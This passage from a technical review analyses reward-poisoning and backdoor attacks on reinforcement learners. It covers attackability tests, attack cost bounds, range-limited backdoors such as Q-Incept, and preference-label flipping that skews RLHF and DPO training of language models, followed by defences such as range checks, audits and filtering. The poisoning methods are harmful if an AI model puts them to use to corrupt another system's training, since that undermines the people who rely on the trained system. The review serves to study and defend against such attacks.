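Suppose an episode is a single choice between a target action with feature 0.5 and a rival with feature 1, and the reward weight is 0.8. The true rewards are then 0.4 and 0.8. To keep the target's reward at 0.4, the false weight must satisfy $0.5\,\theta^\dagger = 0.4$, so $\theta^\dagger = 0.8$ and the rival's reward is still 0.8. The gap, which is the target's reward minus the rival's, is −0.4, so the target is robust.

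Reporting a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the rival would not keep it on the target, because the agent fits one weight to all its data. If it takes the rival in 5 per cent of episodes and receives 0 each time, a least-squares fit gives a weight of about 0.66. The agent then predicts 0.33 for the target and 0.66 for the rival, so it goes back to the rival. The target can come first only if the fitted weight is negative, and every true reward for the target raises the weight. To offset this, the attacker has to change the rewards by at least 0.2 per episode on average throughout training.

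If each action instead has its own feature, the target has features (1, 0), the rival has (0, 1) and the weights are (0.4, 0.8). The true rewards are still 0.4 for the target and 0.8 for the rival. Keeping the target's reward unchanged fixes only the first weight, so the attacker can lower the second to 0, which puts the target ahead by 0.4. The attacker has to change the reward by 0.8 each time the agent tries the rival, but a no-regret learner tries it in a shrinking share of episodes.

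Only the features differ between the two cases. An agent that ignored the features in the first case and kept a separate average for each action would still be a no-regret learner, but a small amount of poisoning would mislead it, as in the second case. The environment's intrinsic robustness therefore protects only agents that generalise in the right way.

A target can also be out of reach when the attacker can lower any one rival's reward but not all of them at once. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) developed the one-step version of the test in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* and gave an example with three actions. The actions have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the weights are (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose the first action. Keeping that action's reward at 1 fixes the second weight at 1 and leaves the first weight, $\alpha$,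 free. The rivals' rewards become $2+\alpha$ and $2-\alpha$, so lowering one raises the other, and at least one is always 2 or more. Without the third action, the attacker could set $\alpha$ to −2, which lowers the second action's reward to 0.

### Both directions of the proof

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker uses the solution's weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ to replace the reward with $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h^\dagger$ whenever the agent departs from the target or reaches a state that the target never visits. The target's true rewards already fit these weights, so all the rewards the agent receives are consistent with a linear MDP in which the target leads by $\epsilon^*$. Each episode with a departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the agent's regret $R_T$, so at most $R_T/\epsilon^*$ episodes can include one, and the total change to the rewards in each is bounded. With a regret of $10\sqrt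 T$ and a gap of 0.1, that is at most 10 per cent of a million episodes, or 1 per cent of a hundred million.

This argument relies on $Q^\dagger$, which assumes that the agent returns to the target policy after a departure, but the agent may earn more by not returning. Suppose a departure leads to a state off the target's path, where the target action earns 0 and another action earns 1. If the false weights make $Q^\dagger$ 0.3 lower for the departure than for the target action, an agent that departs and then takes the other action earns 0.7 more than one that follows the target policy. An attacker can often prevent this by also lowering the rewards off the path, but no condition in the problem requires it.

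For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need one example of a no-regret learner that resists the attack. They use LSVI-UCB, the algorithm from *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. LSVI-UCB fits its weights to past rewards and estimated future values, adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely seen, and takes the action with the highest total.

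Suppose that $\epsilon^*$ is negative, but an attack with little total corruption makes this learner follow the target almost always. Nearly all the learner's data then come from target actions with true rewards, and the corruption is too small to affect the averages. The part of the weights that determines the Q-values of target actions therefore approaches its true value, and the attacker can influence only the rest. But the learner keeps choosing the target action even though that action's bonus has almost vanished, so it must estimate that action's Q-value to be at least as high as any other's. These estimates would give a solution with a gap of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption that the best gap is negative.

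Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues modify LSVI-UCB in their proof, although they call the learner "vanilla". The algorithm's regularisation term, which pulls the weights towards zero, normally has a constant strength of 1. In the proof, its strength in episode $t$ is $4HS\sqrt{dt}$, where $S$ is the number of states. The regret bound then grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

The stronger pull is supposed to keep the learner's weights below $1/(2S)$, so that the solution built from them stays within the size limit. It can't do this in general, because the data eventually outweigh a term that grows only as $\sqrt t$. In the one-feature example, the limit would be 0.5, but the estimated weight approaches 0.8. The proof therefore has a gap for targets that are unreachable only because of the size limit. This gap doesn't affect the one-feature and three-action examples, because no false weights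 of any size would work there.

The result also concerns one exact target policy. An attacker who cannot teach that policy may be able to teach a slightly different one that serves the same purpose. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to a set of acceptable policies, provided they all visit the same states.

### Tests on learned representations

HalfCheetah is not a linear MDP in any obvious set of features, so the researchers learn features with CTRL, a method from *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022). CTRL explores the task with SAC and trains neural networks to produce features in which the rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The test then applies to these learned features.

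The three main tasks are HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The attacker wants the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, the car to climb the left-hand hill instead of the right-hand one, and the pendulum, which the agent is supposed to swing upright and balance, to stay at 90 degrees. The researchers obtained each target policy by training an agent in a copy of the task with different rewards. They also tested FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square.

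Each run of CTRL produces a different representation, so the test result can differ between runs on the same task. The researchers repeated the runs until they had 100 representations with a positive gap and 100 without for each task. They then ran the white-box attack on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes and measured success in two ways. The first measure is whether the total reward change in later episodes falls below a straight line fitted to the first 500 episodes. The second is based on the agent's behaviour, for example whether the robot's average speed is negative or the pendulum's average angle is within 5 degrees of the target. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the test.

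| Task | Vulnerable: cost growth slows | Vulnerable: agent shows target behaviour | Robust: cost growth does not slow | Robust: agent does not show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

For the vulnerable representations, this is good evidence that the attack works when the problem has a solution. The FrozenLake figure is weaker evidence, because the attack counts as successful there if the agent fails to reach the goal, and an agent that had learned nothing would also fail.

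The results for the robust representations are harder to interpret, because the attack takes its false rewards from the same optimisation problem as the test. When the best gap is negative, even the best false weights give some other action a higher value than the target action, so an agent that learns well should not adopt the target. The results therefore show only that this attack fails where it should. To show that no efficient attack works, the researchers would have to try attacks that don't depend on the test. They include the adaptive target attack as a baseline in their training curves, but give no success rates for it.

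A simpler explanation for some failures is that the learned features were too poor to represent the target policy. The researchers stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand to obtain enough representations of both kinds, and they note that its representations become more alike as it converges. An attack with an unlimited budget would have been a useful control, because if the agent still could not learn the target, the cause would be the features rather than the limited budget.

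The cost measure is also lenient. If the attacker changes the rewards by 10 per episode for the first 500 episodes and by 9 per episode after that, the total change falls below the fitted line. It therefore counts as growing more slowly than training time, even though it still grows linearly with training time.

Continuous actions raise a more basic difficulty. If the features vary smoothly with the action, as a neural network's usually do, an action very close to the target action has almost the same features and therefore almost the same Q-value, whatever the weights. The target's gap over all other actions can then never be positive, and every target would count as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that the analysis carries over to continuous spaces essentially unchanged. They presumably found positive gaps for HalfCheetah because they compared the target action with a limited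 sample of others, in which case the result depends on the sample.

### Whose robustness the test measures

The HalfCheetah simulator and the backwards-running target are the same in every run, yet the target counts as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. The result therefore applies to the learned representation. The researchers accept that it may not hold for the underlying task, although their conclusion says it accurately predicts attack success in the original environments. Someone testing whether a real robot is safe could get a different answer each time they ran CTRL.

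An experiment on artificial linear MDPs suggests why. Each MDP had 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, and the researchers added random noise to the test's inputs to see whether the sign of $\epsilon^*$ changed. When the true gap was more than 0.1 from zero, noise in the reward weights almost never changed the sign. Within 0.1 of zero, the test still gave the right sign in 94 per cent of cases at a noise level of 0.05, but in only 60 per cent at 0.2. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign, but noise in the features, which CTRL has to learn, often did, even at low levels.

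The robustness also depends on the agent using those features. The victims in these experiments were LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB, which builds on CTRL's representation. DQN, TD3 and PPO learn their own features as they train, and an attacker's false rewards can influence which features they learn. The theorem takes the features as given, so it does not cover these agents.

The training curves also show the distance between the agent's policy and the target, measured as the straight-line distance between the weights of the two policy networks. The fall towards zero in the vulnerable representations is informative because networks with identical weights behave identically. But a large distance doesn't show that the policies differ, since two networks can behave identically with very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the order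 of the weights but not the policy. The researchers checked behaviour directly for the success rates in the table, partly because the weight distance was so volatile.

### Finding a cheap attack without knowing the environment

A black-box attacker may be unable to find an attack that needs little reward poisoning, even if one exists. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies agents that choose a combination of options at once, and shows that whether a problem is attackable can depend on whether the attacker knows the problem in advance.

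Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage black-box attack. The attack first makes the agent follow the target policy to observe the reward that policy yields, then calculates a penalty.

1. Using only the features, the attacker looks for weights that would rank the target action above all others.
2. For up to $T_1$ episodes it replaces the rewards so that the agent's Q-values should match this ranking. A Q-value includes future rewards, so the attacker estimates from the observed next states what each action leads to, and corrects for it. Once the estimates are precise enough, it keeps the false rewards fixed.
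3. The agent now mostly follows the target. The attacker still sees the true rewards, and uses them to estimate the target policy's true Q-values.
4. From these it calculates how much the agent could gain by each departure, with an allowance for error. It then looks for a penalty that exceeds this gain for every departure and is zero for every target action.
5. For the rest of training it applies the penalty to departures. Target actions keep their true rewards, apart from corrections that offset the false ones from the first stage.

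If the attacker finds no suitable weights or penalty, the algorithm reports the target as non-attackable. The researchers point out that this means only that their construction failed, and that another attack might succeed.

Up to logarithmic factors, the total cost is at most of the order of

$$H T_1 + d^{3/2} H^{5/2} S\left(\sqrt{T\,T_1} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right).$$

A longer first stage raises the attack cost and leaves the agent with more false data, but it gives the attacker better estimates. Setting $T_1$ proportional to $\sqrt T$ balances these effects best, and the total cost then grows as $T^{3/4}$. Wang and colleagues had already obtained the same rate for a two-stage attack on one-step problems. In their simulations, with 30 actions and 10,000 rounds, the cost per round was nearly constant during the first stage and much lower afterwards. They also point out that an agent could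 notice the change in the rewards between the stages.

The rate is favourable, but the factor in front of it is very large. With 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, as in the artificial problems above, $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S$ is 200,000. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who falsified every reward could change them by at most 10 in total per episode. Ignoring logarithms and unknown constants, the bound drops below that maximum only after about $10^{17}$ episodes. In tasks with continuous states, $S$ is infinite, so the bound is vacuous.

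The guarantee also requires the learner to build a model of the environment and act on the most favourable version that its data allow, which no common deep learning algorithm does. The attacker must know the features and have a certified set of states in which every episode starts and which no action can leave. Such a set contains every state the agent can reach, and the target must beat the alternatives in all of them, not only on its own path. The theorem also assumes that both stages succeed and that the learner's regret stays within a given bound after the rewards change between stages.

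These assumptions obscure a conflict in step 4. The attacker estimates Q-values from episodes in which the agent followed the target, so the data cover only the directions of the target's features. A penalty that leaves the target's rewards unchanged can act only in the other directions, where the attacker has no data and must allow for large errors in its estimates. If the target's features covered every direction, the estimates would be good, but no such penalty would exist.

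The experiments use a simpler version of the attack, which makes light changes to the rewards up to step 5,000, estimates the missing quantities by regression, and then penalises departures. The success rates in the table come from the white-box attack, so they don't measure how well this version works.

### When false rewards must stay between 0 and 1

In the second stage, the attacker raises any false reward below 0 to 0 to keep it within the permitted range. The proof relies on this adjustment only lowering rewards, but changing −0.2 to 0 raises the reward and weakens the penalty. Rangi and colleagues give an example in which the range limit makes the target unreachable, even for an attacker who knows the environment.

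The environment has two states, and an episode lasts two steps. In either state the agent can stay or switch to the other.

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to always stay, and can change the reward only when the agent switches. From state 1, the target policy earns 0.25 twice, or 0.5. An agent that switches first and then stays in state 2 receives a reported reward of at least 0 for the switch and then the true 0.6. Its total is at least 0.6, which beats the target policy by at least 0.1. If the attacker could report −0.2 for the switch, the total would be 0.4 and the attack would work. This is why Rangi and colleagues' attack on a single learner, which reports very low false rewards, can teach any target policy when rewards are unlimited.

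The example depends on the rule that target actions keep their true rewards in both states. The rule reduces the attacker's total change to the rewards only in states that the agent keeps visiting. If every episode began in state 1, an agent that followed the target would never see state 2, and the attacker could report 0 for everything there with little total change. Switching would then earn nothing. For the target to be robust, meaning that reaching it requires a large total change, some episodes must begin in state 2.

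Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present the example as a special case of their test, with a gap of −0.1. That figure is correct only if the size limit in their optimisation problem is replaced by a requirement that false rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their limit allows false rewards well below 0 here, which would make the gap positive.

Rangi and colleagues show that tampering with actions alone fails in the same environment, because the attacker cannot make trying to switch look worse than staying. If the attacker lets the agent switch, the agent earns 1 and 0.6. If the attacker makes it stay instead, it earns 0.25 twice, the same as under the target.

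An attacker who can change both actions and rewards succeeds. Whenever the agent departs from the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to switch at the first step therefore stays in state 1 and ends the episode with 0.25 instead of 0.5. The attacker needs to know nothing about the environment except which actions the target would take. Against any learner whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the number of changed actions and the total change to the rewards also grow as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and no attack can guarantee success against all such learners at a slower rate. The attacker must correct more departures when the target's smallest true reward is close to 0, because a reported 0 is then hardly worse and the agent takes longer to learn the difference.

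## Attackers who cannot write any reward they like

Rangi and colleagues' two-state example shows that a target can become unreachable when false rewards must stay within the range of the true ones. The attacks on the Gym and MuJoCo tasks had no such limit. In HalfCheetah, they could subtract 42 from a reward of about 12. This assumes that the attacker can write any number into the reward signal and that the agent will accept it. Some attackers can change rewards but must keep them within the normal range. Others do not change the rewards themselves, because the agent gets them from a model trained on human judgements.

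### Backdoor attacks under a range limit

The best experimental evidence on range limits comes from backdoor attacks. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observations, such as a small pattern in the corner of a game screen. It then takes one action the attacker chose in advance, whatever the consequences. To train this behavior, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training steps and falsifies the rewards on those steps.

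Two earlier backdoor attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, assume the attacker can write rewards of any size. When the trigger is present, TrojDRL gives a fixed bonus for the target action and an equal penalty for any other. SleeperNets calculates a reward that cancels whatever the agent would go on to earn, so only the attacker's preference for the target action remains. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) found that these attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs clip or normalise rewards, which would remove much of the effect even if nobody was looking for an attack.

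A small example from the same paper shows why clipping matters. In the starting state, the ordinary action earns 0 immediately and 1 at every later step, forever. The target action earns 0 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, so TrojDRL needs a bonus and a penalty of more than 49.5 each to make the target action look better. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can at most report 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1, and the ordinary action is still worth 99. TrojDRL sometimes also forces the agent to take the target action during training, but this affects only how often the agent tries the action and doesn't change its value.

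An attacker who did not care about the agent's normal performance could also report 0 at all the later steps, and the target action would then have the higher return, 1 against 0. A backdoor attacker can't do this, since the agent must still perform well when the trigger is absent. A range limit therefore restricts backdoor attacks more than attacks that may ruin the agent's behaviour everywhere.

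Rathbun and colleagues tested both attacks and their own new attack, Q-Incept, against PPO on seven tasks. Each attack had to keep its false rewards between the lowest and highest true rewards it had seen so far. The table shows how often the trained agent took the target action when it saw the trigger, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Steps with trigger | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
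|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge (driving) | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |

The earlier attacks failed on four tasks and partly worked on Q\*bert and Safety Car. The limit made no difference on Breakout, where the target action is to stand still. A player can often do that for several steps without harm, whereas one wrong move in Frogger can end the game. This fits the earlier condition on penalties, which requires the attacker to outweigh whatever the agent gains by avoiding the target action. When that gain is small, a reward within the normal range is enough.

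More poisoning sometimes made the earlier attacks less effective. In Frogger, both succeeded about 45 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared in 0.1 per cent of steps, but almost never when it appeared in 0.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that, with capped rewards, the target action is a poor choice even in the poisoned environment, and more triggered steps give the agent more chances to learn this. Some of the successes at 0.1 per cent may also come from agents that would have chosen the target action without any attack.

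Q-Incept gets round the range limit by falsifying the observations and actions in the agent's training record as well as the rewards, so that the target action appears to have led to results that a better action produced. When Rathbun and colleagues left the recorded actions alone and kept the rest of the attack, its success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the full version. So Q-Incept's results don't show that an attacker who can change only rewards would succeed within the normal range. Q-Incept also needs access to the recorded experience before the agent learns from it, and it trains its own Q-network. The black-box attacker of Xu and colleagues lacks the memory and computing power to train one.

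Q-Incept did worst on Highway Merge, and the two earlier attacks almost never succeeded there either. The task's rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot impose a real penalty. A crash also ends the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designing tasks this way might offer some protection. That protection would be limited, though, because Q-Incept's success rate rose to 93 per cent when they gave it a pre-trained Q-network.

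### Changing labels instead of rewards

In many systems there is no reward function to tamper with. People compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and say which is better. A reward model then learns to give the preferred one a higher score, and the agent trains on these scores. The usual assumption is that a person prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

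$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(R(i) - R(j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a clip. The attacker's move is to swap the label, so that the worse clip counts as the better one. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that swaps labels only in comparisons on a chosen topic, after which the reward model scores answers on that topic too high or too low. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, point out that the people who give such feedback are often anonymous and that, since preferences are subjective, there is no gold standard to check it against. The owner of a simulator can recompute a true reward, but nobody can recompute a true preference.

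The ten-step task with actions R and L shows how the attacker's problem changes. R earns 1 and L earns 0.2. If every comparison shows two episodes that differ at a single step, with R in one and L in the other, people prefer the episode with the extra R 69 per cent of the time, because $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. With enough labels, the reward model recovers the true gap of 0.8. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels at random lowers that share to about 58 per cent and shrinks the learned gap to 0.31, but the model still gives R the higher reward.

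An attacker who flips only labels that favour R does better. Flipping 19 per cent of all labels makes the two actions look equal, and flipping more puts L ahead. To match the effect of subtracting 2 from every reward for R, which turns the gap into −1.2, the attacker must flip 46 per cent. An attacker who can change rewards directly gets the same result by changing them only when the agent takes R, which soon happens on about 5 per cent of steps.

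Results on per-step penalties therefore do not carry over to attacks on comparison labels. The direct attacks need few changes because the agent stops taking penalised actions, which leaves the attacker little to change. In a fixed set of comparisons, the number of labels that favour R stays the same however the agent behaves. The label attacker, however, has to change each label only once, because the reward model repeats the false value every time the agent takes R. Flipping 46 per cent of 1,000 labels takes 460 changes, while changing the reward on 5 per cent of 600,000 training steps takes 30,000.

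An attacker who can only change labels also cannot set the size of a penalty, because a label records only which clip is better. Each label covers a whole clip, so the reward model has to assign rewards to individual steps, and its errors can affect actions that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Xu and Singh's guarantee for targeted attacks requires target actions to keep their true rewards, which a label attacker cannot ensure.

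*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives exactly how much flipping one preference label changes the gradient in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labels without a reward model. The paper assumes a log-linear policy, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, $\theta$ the policy's weights and $\beta$ a constant that scales the comparison. The loss for one label is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $z = \beta(\theta^\top v - b)$, where $b$ comes from a fixed reference policy. The gradient of this loss is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))v$ with the true label and $\beta\sigma(z)v$ with the flipped one, so flipping the label changes the gradient by $\beta v$.

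The weights have dropped out, so a flip pushes training by the same amount at every point. If feature vectors have length at most 1, this push has length at most $2\beta$. If the gradient of the clean training objective at the attacker's target policy has length $G$, the attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips to cancel it. An attacker who writes rewards directly can often make fewer changes by making each one larger, but an attacker who flips labels can flip each label only once. Even this many flips may not be enough, because the attacker can only flip comparisons already in the data, and these may not push in the right direction.

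In a small test on real preference data, the attack flipped 7 of 50 labels. The resulting policy was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the attacker's target. However, the researchers had constructed the target by choosing seven labels to flip, so the test shows that their method can find an attack known to exist, which is easier than reaching a target chosen for its content.

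### How much robust training recovers

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies false labels in simulated robot control. Its method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$ along with the reward model $R$, and assumes that the annotator prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability $\sigma(\alpha_k(R(i)-R(j)))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The method treats an annotator's labels as honest when trust is positive, nearly ignores them when trust is near zero, and reverses them when trust is negative, so it can learn even from someone who consistently lies.

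The labels alone are not enough to identify who is lying. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so honest annotators look the same as liars with opposite preferences. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting the reward model at zero and trusting everyone equally, so that the first updates follow the majority.

In synthetic tests with three honest annotators and one adversarial one, the method found the right sign in all 200 runs when the reward model started at zero, but in only 36 per cent when it started from large random values. With one honest annotator and three adversarial ones, the method that started at zero was wrong every time. On robot tasks where most annotators were reliable, it learned good policies, while a standard method that weights all annotators equally collapsed.

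This kind of adversarial annotator needs no knowledge of the learner or the environment, which makes it the nearest counterpart to a black-box reward attacker. It is also relatively easy to defend against, because it lies about everything. Someone who answered honestly except on one kind of behaviour might keep a high trust value, since the method assigns each person only one such value. An attacker with many accounts could also become the majority of annotators.

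Choosing carefully which labels to flip makes a large difference. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels (30 per cent) in a preference dataset collected from Reddit. They trained a log-linear policy on fixed text features rather than a full language model. The scores in the table measure how far, in KL divergence, this policy is from one trained with standard DPO on clean labels, so 0 means no change.

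| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Pull towards the starting policy | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

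The targeted attack moved the policy's score seven times as much as the same number of random flips did. The attacker knows the data, features and training method, so this is a white-box result.

Trimming removes the 48,000 comparisons whose labels could do the most harm if flipped. It works very well when the attacker flips exactly those. Only 42 per cent of the targeted attack's flips were in that group, and trimming did slightly more harm than good against that attack. The correction for random errors was the best defence against random flips, but it made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging by this measure.

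The methods that held up against the targeted attack did so mostly by restraining the policy. Pulling the policy towards its starting point cut the score from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only slightly more, to 0.118. When there is no attack, the same pull makes the result worse by 0.069. WDPO scored almost the same in all four columns, so the attack hardly affected it, but it also never learned the clean policy.

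Yang and colleagues call flipping 30 per cent of labels a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They also ran targeted attacks of different sizes on smaller samples from three datasets. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, the methods with a pull scored two to three times as high as undefended DPO, so the defence did more damage than the attack. At 30 per cent, trimming with a pull scored 41 to 65 per cent lower than undefended DPO. A defender would need some idea of how many labels are false before deciding whether to use such a defence.

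Language models also train on rewards from automatic checkers, such as programs that grade mathematical answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this kind of training that poisons the training prompts without changing the checker.

### What is left of the penalties in the control tasks

A strict range limit would stop some published attacks on control tasks. In CartPole and MountainCar, the true reward is constant, so any change to it falls outside the range.

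The MuJoCo rewards do vary, but not enough to accommodate the penalties used in the tests. A HalfCheetah reward is essentially the robot's forward speed minus a small amount for effort. Changing a reward from 12 to −30 would imply that the robot was running backwards at more than twice its best forward speed.

An attacker who had to stay within the range would still have some room to change rewards. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so if single rewards lie between $\ell$ and $u$, two episode totals can differ by at most $1{,}000(u-\ell)$. The totals span about 12,000, so $u-\ell$ must be at least 12, which is also Xu and colleagues' threshold for the per-step bound.

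The attacker could lower a reward by the full 12 or more only when the true reward was at the top of the range, because a reward near the bottom can hardly go lower. In the example with R and L, true rewards run from 0.2 to 1. The attacker can lower R's reward only to 0.2, which ties it with L. To put L ahead, the attacker must also raise L's reward, and must keep doing so at nearly every step once the agent prefers L, which uses up the step budget.

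Xu and Singh's targeted attack fits within a range limit better, but mainly late in training. With a penalty of 50 per unit of distance, an agent 0.08 from the target action loses 4, and a reward of 8 instead of 12 looks ordinary in HalfCheetah. Early in training, the agent is further from the target and earns less. If its true reward is 5 and the training program clips rewards at 0, every action more than 0.1 from the target receives 0. Beyond that distance, moving closer to the target doesn't raise the reward, so the agent gets no guidance towards it. The same happens outside the radius in the neighbourhood attack.

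An experiment could easily check these calculations. Xu and colleagues could rerun action evasion under the rule that Rathbun and colleagues imposed, keeping every false reward between the lowest and highest true rewards seen so far. A black-box attacker could follow this rule by tracking those two values. The nearest evidence is the test of penalty size on the discrete Gym tasks, where small penalties did little harm.

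## Learners and checks that resist corrupted rewards

The attackers that Rathbun and colleagues tested had to keep every false reward within the range of the true ones. A training program can enforce this limit by checking each reward before the agent learns from it. The agent's owner can also compare a sample of rewards with a trusted source. Neither measure requires a new learning algorithm, but other defences change the learner so it copes with the false rewards that get through.

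### Range checks and audits

The best evidence for range checks is that two backdoor attacks failed on four of seven tasks once their rewards had to stay within the allowed range. That range has to come from a trustworthy source, such as the task's specification. If the program inferred the range from the rewards it received, an attacker present from the first step could widen it.

A program that finds an out-of-range reward can clip it, discard it or stop training. In the two-action example, R earns 1, L earns 0.2 and the attacker subtracts 2 whenever the agent takes R. Clipping the resulting −1 to 0.2 leaves the two actions tied. If the program discards the false rewards, the agent has no data about R. An agent whose estimates start at 0 settles on L, so the attacker still succeeds. An agent whose estimates start at 1 keeps taking R, because its estimate for R stays at 1, and the attacker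 has to use some of its budget at every step. Stopping to investigate is safest, since a reward that the task can't produce means something is wrong with the reward channel.

An audit can also find false rewards that look normal. The owner picks steps at random and compares each recorded reward with a trusted value, such as one recomputed from the simulator's code. If the attacker has altered a share $q$ of the rewards, the owner finds at least one false reward in $n$ checks with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1 per cent, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

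Audits have to run during training, because action evasion can use up its budget early. If the owner of a Hopper agent checks one reward in a thousand, at moments the attacker can't predict, the attacker will alter 1,000 rewards on average before the owner finds one. The chance of altering 3,000 undetected is about 5 per cent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, TD3 still learned fairly well after 3,000 altered rewards, but not after 6,000. An audit at this rate would therefore probably stop the attack before it did most of its damage.

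The table applies both checks to the main attacks. The entries are inferences from how the attacks work, not test results.

| Attack | Range check | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Action evasion and action inducing | Catches the large penalties used on most control tasks | Needs about 300 checks if 1% of rewards are false |
| Adaptive target attack, continuous actions | Catches large early penalties, may miss small later ones | Usually succeeds on the first check |
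| Reward flipping with a large multiplier | Catches it | Needs about 300 checks if 1% of episodes are false |
| U2 while exploring | Misses it if true rewards run from 0 to 1 | Usually succeeds within a few checks |
| Penalties guided by critic disagreement | Probably misses many of them | Needs about eight checks on average |
| Flipped preference labels | Does not apply | Has no trusted answer to compare with |

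If the trusted reward is only approximate, the audit loses much of its advantage against the adaptive target attack, whose changes to the reward become small as the agent learns. An owner who can measure true rewards could also run the current policy from time to time and record its true return. These checks would make a Hopper agent scoring 23 easy to notice, but they wouldn't expose a target policy that scores almost as well as an expert while including one unwanted behaviour.

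### Filtering out corrupted episodes

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* presents a learner that does not need trusted rewards. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm and can change rewards and next states arbitrarily, but only in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes.

No learner can fully overcome such an attacker. Zhang and colleagues construct two environments such that no single policy does well in both, and show that the attacker can make either one look like the other. So for any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to get within $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ of the best value. With 1 per cent of episodes corrupted ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that margin is 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100.

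Their algorithm, Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), builds on natural policy gradient. At each update, this method runs a batch of episodes, and each episode gives a noisy estimate of the Q-value of one state-action pair. It then fits a linear function to these estimates and makes actions with high fitted values more likely. FPG replaces the ordinary fit with a procedure called SEVER:

1. Fit the weights to all the data points.
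2. Calculate how strongly, and in which direction, each point pulls on the weights.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most, and score each point by its squared pull in that direction, measured from the average.
4. If the average score is below a threshold, keep the fit. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, drop every point above it and start again.

Suppose 99 of 100 episodes give an estimate of 10 for the same action, and the attacker changes the estimate from the hundredth to −640. The ordinary fit is the average, 3.5. Each point's score is its squared distance from that average, which is about 42 for each clean point and about 414,000 for the false one. A random cut-off will almost certainly remove the false point and leave the others. If the attacker had only flipped the sign, the false point would be −10 and the average 9.8, so the attack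 would hardly matter even without a filter.

The guarantee is that, up to logarithmic factors and an error that shrinks with more data, FPG's loss of value is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}, \qquad K = \sqrt{\kappa\,|\mathcal A|\,W\,(W+\sigma)}.$$

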